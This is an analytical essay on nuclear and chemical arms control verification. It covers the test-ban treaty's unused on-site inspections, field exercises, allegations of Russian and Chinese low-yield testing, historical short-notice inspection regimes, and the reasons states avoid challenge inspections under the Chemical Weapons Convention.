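The treaty opened for signature in September 1996. It will enter into force 180 days after the last of 44 named states ratifies it. These states took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors at the time. Nine of them have no ratification in effect. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed the treaty, but India, North Korea and Pakistan have not. The US Senate voted against ratification in 1999.

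Any of the nine can keep the treaty out of force by not ratifying it, which is a much stronger veto than a vote on the council. Ratifications by other states cannot replace theirs. CTBTO's *Press Releases* announces that Tonga's ratification in July 2026 completed the treaty's coverage of the Pacific, but that ratification brought entry into force no closer because Tonga is not one of the 44 states that must ratify.

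Russia ratified the treaty in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in November 2023. President Vladimir Putin presented the step as matching the US position, and Russia said it would remain a signatory and keep operating its monitoring stations. The withdrawal took away no inspection rights, since none existed, but it raised the number of ratifications still needed for the treaty to enter into force from eight to nine.

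An inspection could not take place immediately after the treaty entered into force. The Secretariat has up to 60 days to circulate its list of proposed inspectors, and each member then has 30 days to object to names on it. Agreeing on a list could take until about nine months after the final ratification.

The CTBTO's monitoring network is already operating, so the organisation can report a suspected test, but it cannot yet send inspectors to the site. Robert Floyd, who heads the CTBTO, said in 2026 that the network can detect explosions equivalent to 500 tons of TNT or more, according to the Namibian Broadcasting Corporation (2026).

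### Rehearsals in Kazakhstan, Jordan and Namibia

The test ban organisation can practise inspections. Its first full-scale exercise took place in September 2008 at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union had carried out hundreds of nuclear tests. About 200 people took part for roughly a month, with some 50 tonnes of equipment. Tunnels and old radioactivity at the site made the exercise realistic. The organisers' review found enough weaknesses to require an action plan lasting several years.

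The second exercise ran from 3 November to 9 December 2014 beside the Dead Sea in Jordan. More than 200 people and 150 tonnes of equipment went there, and a team of 40 played the inspectors in a search area of nearly 1,000 square kilometres. They used 15 of the 17 techniques that the organisation counts in the treaty, including methods for detecting radioactive gas that nobody had tried in such an exercise before. Lassina Zerbo, then head of the CTBTO, said afterwards that trying to hide a nuclear explosion from its inspectors was hopeless. He overstated the case, because although the equipment worked in the field, there had been no explosion and the organisers had to simulate the decisive evidence.

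A third exercise was due in Sri Lanka in 2025 (CTBTO, *Sri Lanka to host next on-site inspection integrated field exercise in 2025*). Officials there were still preparing for it that January and expected hundreds of delegates and more than €10 million in revenue (Sri Lanka's Ministry of Defence, *Sri Lanka to Host Prominent International Nuclear-Test-Ban Exercise*, 2025). The exercise did not take place there, and in November 2025 the CTBTO (2025) confirmed that Namibia would host it instead, from 10 October to 20 November 2026. The CTBTO (2026) noted in its annual report that it was the first exercise on this scale since Jordan.

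About 250 people, including stand-in inspectors and outside evaluators, took part in the 2026 field exercise in Namibia, according to Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026). The organisers put the point of entry at Walvis Bay and the base in the coastal town of Swakopmund, as planned in CTBTO's *On-Site Inspection Integrated Field Exercise 2026 (IFE26)*. By mid-October, the teams were searching about 900 square kilometres of the Erongo region for sites the organisers had planted, Hartman (2026) reported in *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo*.

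The 42-day exercise in Namibia was long enough to rehearse the early stages and a progress report, but not a full 60-day inspection or an extension. The logistics were also much easier than in a real inspection. Some 150 tonnes of equipment travelled by sea and air to a host that had agreed almost a year earlier. A real team would have six days to arrive, including the council's debate, which is too short to ship heavy equipment from Europe to southern Africa. The inspectors would have to fly everything in or start with a small part of it.

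### Accusations against Russia and China

The five original nuclear powers say they understand the ban as a "zero-yield" standard, which allows them to blow up plutonium with ordinary explosives as long as it never sustains a nuclear chain reaction. American accusations mostly concern experiments that would slightly exceed this limit, or muffled explosions.

In May 2019 Robert Ashley, the director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, said that Russia was probably not keeping to the zero-yield standard. Two weeks later his agency dropped the "probably" and said that Russia had carried out tests that produced nuclear yield. Russia denied it. The United States published no date, location or measurement that an outsider could check. In 2020 the State Department added concerns about China's test site at Lop Nur, citing extensive digging, the use of chambers designed to contain explosions and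 signs that China might be preparing to operate the site year-round.

President Donald Trump announced on 30 October 2025 that he had ordered American nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. A few days later he said in a television interview that Russia and China were testing secretly. Both governments said they were observing their moratoriums, and Trump's energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the planned American tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

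On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, accused China at the Conference on Disarmament of carrying out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He said that China had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons and had concealed its activities by "decoupling", which means setting off the device in a large underground cavity, where the open space absorbs much of the shock before it reaches the rock.

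Floyd replied the same day that the monitoring network had detected nothing at that time consistent with a nuclear test. On 17 February another American official, Christopher Yeaw, said that a station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan, about 700 kilometres from Lop Nur, had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75. Floyd then confirmed that the station had picked up two very small events 12 seconds apart. He said that they were far below the size the network can reliably identify, and that the data alone could not establish their cause.

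These statements are easier to reconcile than they sound. Seismologists have a rule of thumb, derived from much larger Soviet tests in Kazakhstan, that relates magnitude to yield in kilotons:

magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield)

A magnitude of 2.75 gives a yield of about 5 tons. If a cavity muffles an explosion by a factor of 70, which is about the most that experts expect, the true yield could be around 380 tons. That fits the American account, but so does a 5-ton charge of ordinary explosive, and the formula is uncertain for yields so far below those of the tests it was derived from.

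China rejected the accusation and said the United States was looking for an excuse to resume its own testing. In July, *Holding the line* (2026), an opinion article in the state-owned China Daily, presented the country's thirty-year moratorium as proof of its "restraint, reliability, and responsibility". *Sprengstoff für die internationale Sicherheit*, a German analysis by Rombach and Wirth, treats the charge as serious but unconfirmed, which seems right given the public evidence.

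In September, Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that American officials had been holding quiet talks with China about its growing arsenal amid doubts over its compliance with the test ban. On 30 September the United States set off conventional explosives underground to improve its detection of low-yield tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, explained that the blast took place in a tunnel and imitated a decoupled explosion. The experiment suggests that American specialists are not yet satisfied with their ability to recognise such an explosion.

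### What an inspection could have settled

If the treaty had been in force in June 2020, with both countries as members, a prompt inspection at Lop Nur might well have been informative. China tested there from 1964 to 1996, so long-lived fission products in the soil would have proved little, but argon-37 would have been very hard to attribute to anything other than a recent test. Even after a 30-day wait, about half of it would have remained when the team arrived.

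Getting an inspection team into China would have been difficult. A faint signal at one station locates an event only roughly, so the United States would have needed other technical evidence to map the inspection area, and would have had to hand that evidence over. It would then have needed 30 votes while the head of the monitoring organisation was saying the cause was unknown. Finding no gas would not have completely cleared China, because an explosion in a large cavity cracks less of the surrounding rock and may leave fewer paths for gas to reach the surface.

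By the time DiNanno spoke, 2,055 days had passed. That is almost 59 half-lives of argon-37, enough to leave less than one part in 10¹⁷ of the original gas. The cavity, if there was one, would still exist, and radar or seismic surveys might find it. But China could say that it had dug the space for experiments that the treaty allows. To prove otherwise, inspectors would need debris from the cavity's walls, which would require drilling or permission to enter the tunnel.

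The procedure is less suited to the accusations against Russia. An experiment that releases the energy of a few kilograms of TNT inside a steel vessel may cause no detectable tremor and leak no gas. Without a detected event, an accuser would struggle to supply the time, coordinates and margins of error that a request must contain. Even if inspectors reached the site, they would find a laboratory that both sides agree is lawful, and they could not tell what had happened there a month earlier.

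Someone has to be present with instruments during experiments on that scale, because the burst of neutrons that would reveal a chain reaction comes at the moment of firing and lasts only a fraction of a second. In June 2023, Jill Hruby, who then ran the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, proposed that the nuclear powers let each other bring radiation detectors to their permitted underground experiments.

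## Short-notice inspections that states did carry out

Since 1987, states have let foreign inspectors visit armies, missile bases and nuclear plants thousands of times at a few days' notice or less. No challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention or on-site inspection under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has ever taken place. The earliest arrangement for short-notice visits was also the one most like a challenge inspection.

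### Thirty-six hours to see a Soviet exercise

In September 1986, the United States, Canada and every European country except Albania agreed in Stockholm on rules to make a surprise attack in Europe harder to prepare. A state had to announce any exercise involving 13,000 troops or 300 tanks at least 42 days ahead. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures*, another state could demand an inspection wherever compliance was "in doubt".

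The request had to give reasons and the coordinates of the area. The host had to agree within 24 hours. Inspectors could enter the country within 36 hours of the request and then had 48 hours to inspect the area from the ground, the air or both. A team had at most four inspectors and could split into two groups. The host accompanied them and could keep them away from sensitive installations, but it could not close a whole training ground to prevent an inspection.

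No council voted on requests for Stockholm inspections. The two governments could argue about whether the reasons for a request were good enough, but the argument could not stop or delay the visit. Inspectors could go to exercises the host had announced and to places where the requesting state believed an undeclared one was under way. The timetable was also much shorter than the one for chemical weapons inspections. A Stockholm inspection could be over within about four days of the request, when a chemical weapons team could still be waiting outside an undeclared factory.

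The Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved* reported that Moscow had never before accepted automatic inspection of its conventional forces deep inside its own territory. Military leaders in several countries, including the Soviet Union, had resisted the idea. Lundin argues that the inspections were too few to prevent a surprise attack and mattered mainly as a sign that states intended to keep their word.

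Under the quota, no country had to accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one from the same state. The limit protected hosts from harassment, but it created a loophole, because a state's allies could use up its quota with friendly visits. A statement attached to the document therefore recorded an understanding that states would not use their alliances to get around the inspection system. The Soviet Union and its allies also declared that they would not inspect each other, which left all three yearly inspections of the Soviet Union to other states.

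The United States made the first request in August 1987 and sent a team to a Soviet exercise near Minsk. The Soviet Union and its allies soon inspected NATO exercises. Schärli, who took part in the Stockholm negotiations, reviewed the first 18 inspections and found that the reports suggested a general will to follow the rules, though he had heard rumours that some hosts or inspectors had not kept to the spirit of them. In December 1990 Douglas Hogg, a British Foreign Office minister, told Parliament that the "challenge on-site inspection regime" had become a routine and regular part of the agreement, according to Hansard.

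### The accusation disappears from the text

The Vienna Document replaced the Stockholm rules in 1990, and governments revised it four times by 2011. It kept the 24-hour reply, the 36-hour entry and the quota of three. It also added evaluation visits, in which a foreign team checks the information a state has supplied about a military unit. These visits require five days' notice. A state has to accept one a year for every 60 units it reports, up to 15.

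In 1994 the negotiators removed the reference to doubt from the paragraph on inspections. Lachowski (2004), in *Confidence- and Security-Building Measures in the New Europe*, calls this a sign of the times. The change seems to have followed practice, since Hogg had called the inspections routine more than three years earlier, when the text still described them as a response to suspicion.

The encyclopedia article *Vienna Document* gives an average of 90 inspections and 45 evaluation visits a year from 1992 to 2012, or roughly 1,900 inspections in all. In its *Meeting of the Heads of Verification Centres*, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose members apply the document, put inspections and visits combined at around 150 a year.

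Inspections were far more frequent in some countries than in others. By May 1993, Britain had carried out three inspections in Belarus and Russia, along with ten evaluation visits, and reported "no problems of substance" (Hansard (1993)). It received only one inspection between 1992 and March 1997, from a Russian team that watched 3 Commando Brigade on exercise in Scotland (Hansard (1997)).

Lachowski found that inspecting states used up the quotas of popular target countries in the first months of each year. Once a country had received its three inspections, it knew it could refuse all others until January. A government could therefore accept three inspections in February and hide something in the autumn without having to accept another. States discussed spreading the visits over the year, and from 1999 no country had to accept more than two evaluation visits a month, but that rule did not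 apply to inspections.

Another weakness was the exception for force majeure, or events outside a state's control. An inspection prevented by such events did not count against the quota, and in 2004 states were still trying to agree on what the term covered. The lack of a clear definition mattered during the pandemic. Inspections in Europe stopped in 2020 and resumed that August with one involving the United States and Russia at Munster in northern Germany, according to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency (2020), the US body that supports such visits. In January 2022 Russia suspended its participation, again citing the pandemic, while its troops were massing around Ukraine.

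Ukraine used a separate procedure in the Vienna Document to ask about the build-up. Russia did not answer, and Ukraine called an emergency meeting for 15 February. Russia invaded nine days later. It withdrew permanently from the document that March, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *The Vienna Document on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (2025). Most other members still carry out inspections. Russian consent to an inspection probably would not have changed much, because anyone could see the troops on satellite images, and four officers with binoculars could not have determined what Moscow intended to do with them.

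### Surprise visits to missile bases

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which took effect on 1 June 1988, gave inspectors less time on site than the Stockholm rules but far more control over what happened before they arrived. The final text dropped the idea of inspecting any suspicious place and limited inspections to an agreed list of sites. These were routine inspections by the definitions used for the chemical treaty, but inspectors could choose the site and keep their choice secret until after they landed.

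A short-notice inspection ran as follows:

1. The inspecting side announced at least 16 hours ahead that a team would land at a particular point of entry.
2. Between 4 and 24 hours after landing, the team named the site.
3. Within an hour of that, the host had to stop moving any treaty-limited missiles, launchers and support equipment out of the site.
4. Within nine hours, the host had to bring the team there. The inspection lasted 24 hours, with a possible extension of eight.

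The host therefore had nine hours' warning about the site, and for eight of those it could not lawfully remove any equipment covered by the freeze. The chemical treaty has no such freeze. A truck-mounted missile can be driven away about as easily as a barrel of chemicals, so the difference comes from the rules rather than the weapons' mobility. However, the freeze was easier to write for missiles because both sides had listed the types of equipment it covered. There is no such list of forbidden items for a chemical plant, and stopping all its lorries would halt a lawful business.

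Inspections under the treaty began with a check of every listed site. American teams visited 16 Soviet bases in the first week, and Soviet teams visited seven American ones, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviet Missile Inspectors*. Five Soviet teams, with 50 inspectors and 30 support staff, arrived at Travis Air Force Base in California on a single plane and overwhelmed the officials processing them. A history of the treaty's inspections on the Federation of American Scientists website gives a Soviet colonel's count of 108 American inspections in the first six weeks. By then Soviet teams had checked 26 of the 31 sites on the American side.

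The short-notice quota began after that. On 27 September 1988 ten Soviet inspectors landed at Rhein-Main Air Base in West Germany and announced the first of these visits, the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets, Adhering to INF Treaty, Make Surprise Tour of U.S. Base* (1988) reported. Each side could make 20 a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for five more:

20 × 3 + 15 × 5 + 10 × 5 = 185

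That is fewer than it sounds. The Americans had 133 Soviet sites to visit in the opening round. If they had spread 20 inspections at random over that many sites, without repeats, each site would have had a 15 percent chance of a visit in a given year and a 39 percent chance over three years. The real odds were better, because sites closed as the missiles went and American intelligence could suggest where to look. (Each side also kept permanent monitors at one of the other's missile factories.)

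All these rights ended in May 2001, thirteen years after the treaty took effect, although the treaty remained in force until 2 August 2019. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which became the main American reason for leaving. Baker reasonably counts the development of a banned missile among the violations that nuclear verification systems detected. In this case the evidence came from American intelligence, as inspections had ended years earlier.

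### How New START's inspections stopped

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. Satellite images show how many missile silos a country has but not how many warheads each missile carries, so the treaty let inspectors visit a base, pick a missile and count its warheads. They also checked that missiles in storage had not been deployed, as the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains.

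 The notice period was 32 hours before landing, and the inspectors again named the site only after they arrived.

The United States and Russia could each make 18 inspections a year, according to Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?*, which cites the State Department. Neither government had to give a reason for an inspection. The department counted 328 by both sides before inspections stopped. At 18 each per year, the two countries would have made 324 in nine years, so they must have used nearly all the inspections they were allowed.

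In March 2020 both sides agreed to pause inspections because of the pandemic. The United States tried to restart them in 2022. Russia refused that August, arguing that Western sanctions and closed airspace kept its inspectors from travelling and gave the Americans an advantage. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START, citing American support for Ukraine. The United States responded by withholding its data and barring Russian inspectors, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's fact sheet *The End of New START*.

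American knowledge of Russia's compliance declined gradually. The State Department detected no breakout from the limits, but for three years running it reported that without inspections it could not confirm that Russia was keeping to the warhead limit. It thought Russia might have exceeded that limit by a small number of warheads during parts of 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. In September 2025 Russia offered to observe the limits for another year, but without verification. The United States had not formally answered when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

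That month, the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) noted that the treaty's expiry had left no binding limits on the two arsenals and no active negotiations to replace them. Christopher Yeaw, the American official who described the suspicious signal from Lop Nur, denied that there was any informal agreement to keep to the old limits, according to RFE/RL's *New START*.

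### Twenty-four hours, or two

The International Atomic Energy Agency uses an international staff to inspect states, most of which have no right to inspect anyone in return. Its Additional Protocol, written after the discoveries in Iraq, gives inspectors "complementary access", which lets them visit places beyond the rooms where a state keeps its declared nuclear material, normally with at least 24 hours' written notice.

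If inspectors are already at a nuclear site for another reason, they can ask to see any other building there with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. Two hours gives staff time to unlock the building but is too short to dismantle a laboratory. Such a right would have let inspectors into the undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha in Iraq.

The notice must state the reason for the visit, but the agency can visit a nuclear site without any suspicion, simply to check that nothing undeclared is there. If it has found an inconsistency, it must usually let the state explain first, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. The host may arrange managed access to protect commercial secrets. The protocol sets no yearly quota, but it forbids the agency to check everything mechanically. More than 140 states have accepted these terms, and the agency makes dozens of such visits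 in an ordinary year. Baker notes that the agency investigates suspect sites much more often in these states because doing so is politically much easier.

Short-notice access is harder to get when the request carries a real accusation. In January 2020 the International Atomic Energy Agency asked for complementary access to two undeclared places in Iran where it suspected past nuclear work. Iran refused for about seven months, although the rules called for access on 24 hours' notice. Inspectors got into the first place in August and the second in September, and their samples still contained particles of processed uranium.

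### North Korea, 1993

The agency also has an older and stronger power, the special inspection. Under its standard safeguards agreement, it can request one if the information from a state, including explanations and the results of routine inspections, is not enough for the agency to do its job. The condition does not mention a violation. The agency must give notice "as promptly as possible" after consulting with the state, but the agreement sets no deadline in hours.

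In 1992 the agency carried out a special inspection in Romania after the new government asked it to examine secret work done under the fallen dictatorship. The other case was North Korea, which had just let inspectors in for the first time. It declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, a bomb material, from damaged reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990.

The inspectors took swabs at the plant and had laboratories date the plutonium. One form of it, plutonium-241, decays into americium with a half-life of about 14 years, so the amount of americium shows how long ago someone purified the material. The samples had several ages, which pointed to operations in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The waste North Korea showed the inspectors did not match the country's plutonium. American satellite photographs showed two places near the plant that looked like nuclear waste stores, one of them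 hidden under earth and newly planted trees.

The waste could have shown how much plutonium North Korea had actually made, and on 9 February 1993 the agency's head, Hans Blix, requested a special inspection of both sites. North Korea refused, saying they were ordinary military sites. It also objected that the agency was relying on intelligence from the United States, with which North Korea was still technically at war. That objection had some basis, since the agency could hardly have found the sites without American help, but accepting it would have made undeclared sites almost impossible to inspect.

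On 25 February the agency's governing board, having seen the photographs, called on North Korea to grant access within a month. On 12 March, 31 days after Blix's request, North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which required three months' notice. The board found North Korea in breach on 1 April and referred the case to the UN Security Council. In May the council, with China and Pakistan abstaining, asked North Korea to reconsider but imposed no penalty. After direct talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, a day before it would have taken effect.

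In the spring of 1994, North Korea unloaded the fuel from its reactor in a way that destroyed the other main record of how much plutonium it could have made. The United States considered air strikes. In October the two governments signed the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two new power reactors. The deal postponed the disputed inspection until much of the reactor project was complete. It collapsed in late 2002, before the project got that far, and inspectors never examined the waste. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

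The request had some use. North Korea's refusal brought a technical disagreement over samples before the Security Council in less than two months, and the freeze that eventually followed kept the plutonium plant shut for eight years. A shorter deadline would not have helped, because nuclear waste remains informative for decades and North Korea was prepared to leave the treaty to keep the inspectors out, rather than just delay them for a few days while it cleaned up. The agency did not request another special inspection in the following thirty years.

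### Comparing the cases

The deadlines and quotas vary widely, but every arrangement that states used often allowed a visit within about two days.

| Arrangement | Notice | Access | Yearly quota | Inspections made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm Document | Reply within 24 hours | Entry within 36 hours of the request | 3 per host | At least 18 |
| Vienna Document inspections | 36 hours to 5 days before entry, since 1999 | Without delay after entry | 3 per host | About 90 a year, 1992–2012 |
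| INF short-notice inspections | 16 hours before landing | 9 hours after the team names the site | 20, later 15 and 10, per side | Up to 185 allowed per side |
| New START | 32 hours before landing | Team names the site after landing | 18 per side | 328 by both sides |
| IAEA complementary access | 24 hours, or 2 hours during another visit | When the notice ends | None | Dozens a year |
| IAEA special inspection | As promptly as possible after consultation | No fixed deadline | None | Romania; North Korea refused |

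Four other features separate them more clearly than speed does.

| Arrangement | Does a request imply guilt? | May the host refuse? | Does each side inspect the other? | Are visits expected every year? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm Document | On paper | Only above the quota | Yes | Soon became so |
| Vienna Document | Not since 1994 | Only above the quota | Yes | Yes |
| INF and New START | No | Only above the quota | Yes | Yes |
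| IAEA complementary access | Usually not | No | No | Yes |
| IAEA special inspection | In practice | No | No | No |
| Chemical challenge inspection | Yes | No | Any member may request one | No |

Nearly all of these arrangements ban refusal, so the ban does little to explain which rights states used. North Korea in 1993, Iran in 2020 and Russia in 2022 all refused inspections despite such bans. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe let hosts refuse challenge inspections outside declared sites, but not inspections of the declared sites themselves, according to an official analysis on the website of the Federation of American Scientists.

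Reciprocity seems helpful but not essential. It gave the Soviet and American militaries a reason to treat inspectors decently, because their own officers would soon be on the other side's bases. It also gave Russia an argument for closing its bases to inspection once its own inspectors had trouble travelling. Complementary access works without reciprocity, at least in countries with little to hide.

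The remaining explanations, the inspected state's guilt and expectations about what a request meant, are hard to separate. The Stockholm Document required a state to express doubt about another's compliance, yet within four years a minister described the inspections as routine. The legal text on special inspections is neutral, but by 1993 requesting one amounted to accusing a state of building a bomb. How often states used each right probably shaped its meaning more than the wording did, which may help explain why no state requests a challenge inspection under the chemical treaty. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Soviet generals were showing foreigners an exercise they had usually announced six weeks earlier, when East-West relations were at their best of the late Cold War, while North Korea was being asked to uncover evidence against itself.

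## Why states do not ask for challenge inspections

Robert Mathews, an Australian defence scientist who worked on the Chemical Weapons Convention, recalls that in 1992, as negotiators were finishing the treaty, some people expected at least three or four requests for challenge inspections a year in its early years (in Thakur and Haru, eds., 2006, *The Chemical Weapons Convention*). By 2002 there had been none, and the experts at Tucker's workshop agreed that the first was "long overdue", according to the US Justice Department's abstract of Tucker (2002), *Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*. Diplomats and scholars have offered at least seven explanations for the lack of requests, and the cases support some much better than others.

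### Fear of a clean result

In the same book Masahiko Asada, a Japanese professor of international law, lists several reasons why states do not request challenge inspections. The first is the fear that an inspection will clear a guilty state. Chemical weapons are hard to find, especially if the accuser does not know the right site, and the public may conclude from a failed search that the suspect is innocent. A government that wanted to act alone against the suspect would then struggle to justify doing so. Asada thinks this was a major concern for the US government.

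The Shayrat air base in Syria is a good test because the suspected state was inviting inspectors in. The United States said that Syrian aircraft from Shayrat had dropped sarin on the town of Khan Sheikhoun on 4 April 2017, and it fired 59 missiles at the base three days later. On 11 April Syria asked the OPCW to visit both places. Russia and Iran proposed a new inspection team that would have to go to both, but only four other members of the Executive Council supported them, and 21 voted against. Western diplomats suspected that the plan was meant to derail the existing investigation. In late June the Pentagon said it had seen preparations at a particular aircraft shelter on the base for another chemical attack.

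Western governments still showed little interest in a visit, according to The Century Foundation, an American think tank. Chemical weapons experts told the foundation that inspectors would probably find nothing even if the Americans were right. The chemicals would be stored elsewhere, and loading a bomb at the shelter might leave no trace. Syria would then present the empty shelter as proof of its innocence.

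An invited visit differs from a challenge inspection, and the OPCW had reasons to hesitate. Attackers had bombed one of its convoys in 2014, and its mission in Syria had no mandate to say who was responsible for an attack. But governments did not want access even when the host offered it. Fear of a clean result explains their behaviour in Syria well, and the Barzah case later showed that this fear was reasonable. It explains less about Myanmar, where the alleged programme was old, the government offered to cooperate and the answer mattered much less.

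### Secrets, retaliation and the charge of abuse

Asada's third reason is that a request may show the suspect, and other potential violators, what the accuser can see. This is plausible for Iran. At a 2003 conference of the convention's members, the United States said it believed that Iran had stockpiled blister, blood and choking agents and had made some nerve agents, but it did not name a site. The reason is less plausible for Syria, because the Pentagon discussed the shelter at Shayrat with reporters, and in April 2018 three governments bombed the buildings they suspected, revealing which ones they were. A request would have given Syria more warning than the strikes did, but it need not have revealed much more about their sources.

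Fear of retaliation better explains American caution. Iran denied the 2003 accusation and accused the United States of violating the convention, partly through its own legislation. That complaint had some substance, because an American law of 1998 lets the president refuse an inspection of any facility in the United States if it may threaten national security, and the convention contains no right of refusal. In Asada's view, the law would breach the treaty only if a president used it. A retaliatory request could therefore force Washington to choose between opening a sensitive site and violating the convention. According to Tucker, the US Defense Department also regards the 108 hours before inspectors must be let in as an absolute right, as the imaginary government in his scenario did.

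However, Iran could have demanded an inspection in the United States first, at any time since it joined the convention, but it has not. Perhaps neither country wants to break an unspoken truce. Britain had less to fear, since its practice inspections had shown that it could admit inspectors to even its most secret buildings, but it made no request after the Salisbury poisoning or after either poisoning of Alexei Navalny.

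The risk of being found to have abused the right to request an inspection seems too small to explain much of states' reluctance. In such cases, the treaty lets the council consider charging the accuser for some of the costs, but Asada raises this only in a footnote, where he doubts that it influenced the United States. Trapp notes that the council normally needs two thirds of its members to decide a matter of substance, so a finding of abuse would presumably take 28 of 41 votes. A small country might worry about having to pay, but a large one would worry more about the embarrassment.

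### Powerful allies and cheaper substitutes

A powerful ally cannot easily block a challenge inspection, because that takes 31 votes in the council, but it can do much more to protect the suspect from any consequences. UNIDIR (2023), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, observes that political division has often kept the Security Council from enforcing weapons treaties, particularly when the accused is a permanent member or a close ally of one. A government that expects Russia to veto enforcement may therefore see little point in requesting an inspection to prove what it already believes.

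States that accused Syria had a second way to request an inspection. In September 2013 the Executive Council told the Secretariat to inspect, as soon as possible, any site that a member identified as part of the Syrian programme. The Director-General could decline if he thought the inspection unwarranted or if consultations had settled the matter, but the council could not stop it. Trapp reports that no member ever used this right either. Fear of losing a vote therefore cannot explain why they held back. He suggests that governments thought the treaty's formal investigations carried "excessive political risks", and adds that a badly executed one could have damaged the procedure itself.

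They also had less confrontational options. In a report on compliance with the convention, the U.S. government says states should try diplomacy first in most cases, and it calls a challenge inspection an "escalatory step". Arms Control Law's *Novichok and the Chemical Weapons Convention* similarly reads the treaty as encouraging members to see the procedure as a last resort. This is sensible for late declarations and missing forms, which Trapp says the OPCW treated as "implementation deficiencies".

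The missions that the OPCW created for Syria in place of challenge inspections could not enter a building without the Syrian government's consent. Their terms depended on what that government, and later Russia, would support, and member states had never negotiated those terms as they had the treaty's own procedures. Opponents could therefore attack both the missions' methods and their impartiality.

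A government that trusts its own intelligence can also impose sanctions, expel diplomats or launch missiles without waiting for an inspector. It needs an inspection mainly to persuade other governments, and even then it may avoid formal procedures. British officials alluded to an undeclared Russian weapons programme after the Salisbury poisoning, but according to Trapp, Britain never formally raised it at the OPCW as a case of non-compliance. That would have been a smaller step than requesting an inspection.

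### How disuse feeds on itself

In a chapter on underused tools, UNIDIR argues that special inspections and investigations should be normal parts of a treaty, and that states have made them so politically sensitive by not using them that they "may be becoming unusable". One of its examples is the IAEA's special inspection, which has succeeded only in Romania, where the government had asked for it.

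By 2002, Tucker's experts also thought that the gap between routine and challenge inspections had grown much wider than in 1997, and that challenge inspections could no longer be called a "normal" part of the system. The first one would attract many journalists and set a precedent for all the others, so a government would want an exceptionally strong case before requesting it.

Disuse adds to states' other reasons for not requesting challenge inspections, but it cannot explain the first few years, when the procedure had not yet gone long unused. The Stockholm inspections avoided this problem because the first request came within a year of the agreement, when relations were improving, and more soon followed. Members of the chemical treaty had their best chance to establish a similar habit in the late 1990s, but they spent those years chasing overdue declarations.

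### Whether silence could mean success

The lack of requests is not necessarily a failure, though the discussion above assumes it is. The main purpose of a challenge inspection is deterrence, as Asada himself says. If a government knows that inspectors can reach any building at short notice, it may decide not to start a weapons programme, in which case there would be no programme to inspect.

The right can also limit a programme that it does not prevent. A violator has to scatter the work, tell fewer people about it and be ready to clear a plant in five days, which makes the programme slower and more expensive. Britain has listed imposing these extra costs among the aims of challenge inspections. Large-scale production is especially vulnerable to detection. Michael Krepon, an arms control specialist whom Asada quotes, thought that modern equipment could detect traces of an agent in production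 vessels even after extensive cleaning. Most of the convention's 193 members have never faced a serious public accusation, which is consistent with successful deterrence.

Unfortunately, the same record would result if most governments simply had no use for chemical weapons. It would also result if some were cheating and knew that nobody would ask. The chance of exposure through a challenge inspection is

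chance that someone requests one × chance that inspectors find the violation

If a violator expects a 2 percent chance of a request for a challenge inspection and a 60 percent chance that inspectors would then find the violation, its risk of being caught is 1.2 percent. Perfect inspectors would raise that risk only to 2 percent, while a 20 percent chance of a request would raise it to 12 percent. The European Union and Britain have similarly argued that the threat of inspection must be credible to deter anyone, and Britain added that regular inspections would make it a stronger deterrent.

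Three kinds of evidence could help show whether states do not request challenge inspections because the threat of them deters violations or because governments are unwilling to use them. The first is how governments act when they suspect each other. If deterrence were the reason, serious accusations should be rare, and a government that made one should be willing to request an inspection. In cases from Iran to Ukraine, governments have made accusations without requesting one. The second is what violators believed about inspections, which defectors and captured archives may reveal. Third, if one member began to request inspections regularly and others suddenly corrected their declarations, that would suggest that the earlier threat had been too weak.

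Syria is the best evidence so far, and it points toward paralysis. Assad kept undeclared bombs and his air force used sarin in 2017, although any member could have demanded an inspection under either of two procedures. He was hard to deter because he had joined the convention to avoid an attack and was fighting for survival. His behaviour is also not evidence about governments that never started a programme. The threat of inspection may have kept his hidden stock small, but the removal of 1,308 tonnes of declared chemicals is a simpler explanation. If the documents that the new Syrian government has handed over contain plans for hiding weapons from a challenge inspection, Assad's officials at least took the possibility seriously.

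For now, the fairest reading is that the right to request a challenge inspection may have deterred violations by some governments that nobody can identify, but that in the disputes that arose, the accusers did not request one.

### What the rehearsals found

Britain began practice challenge inspections at its own government sites in the late 1980s, while negotiators were still working on the treaty. Brazil, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Sweden, Switzerland and the United States have also held trials. These trials are the nearest thing to experimental evidence on two of the explanations, that states fear exposing secrets and that they fear an inspection finding no violation.

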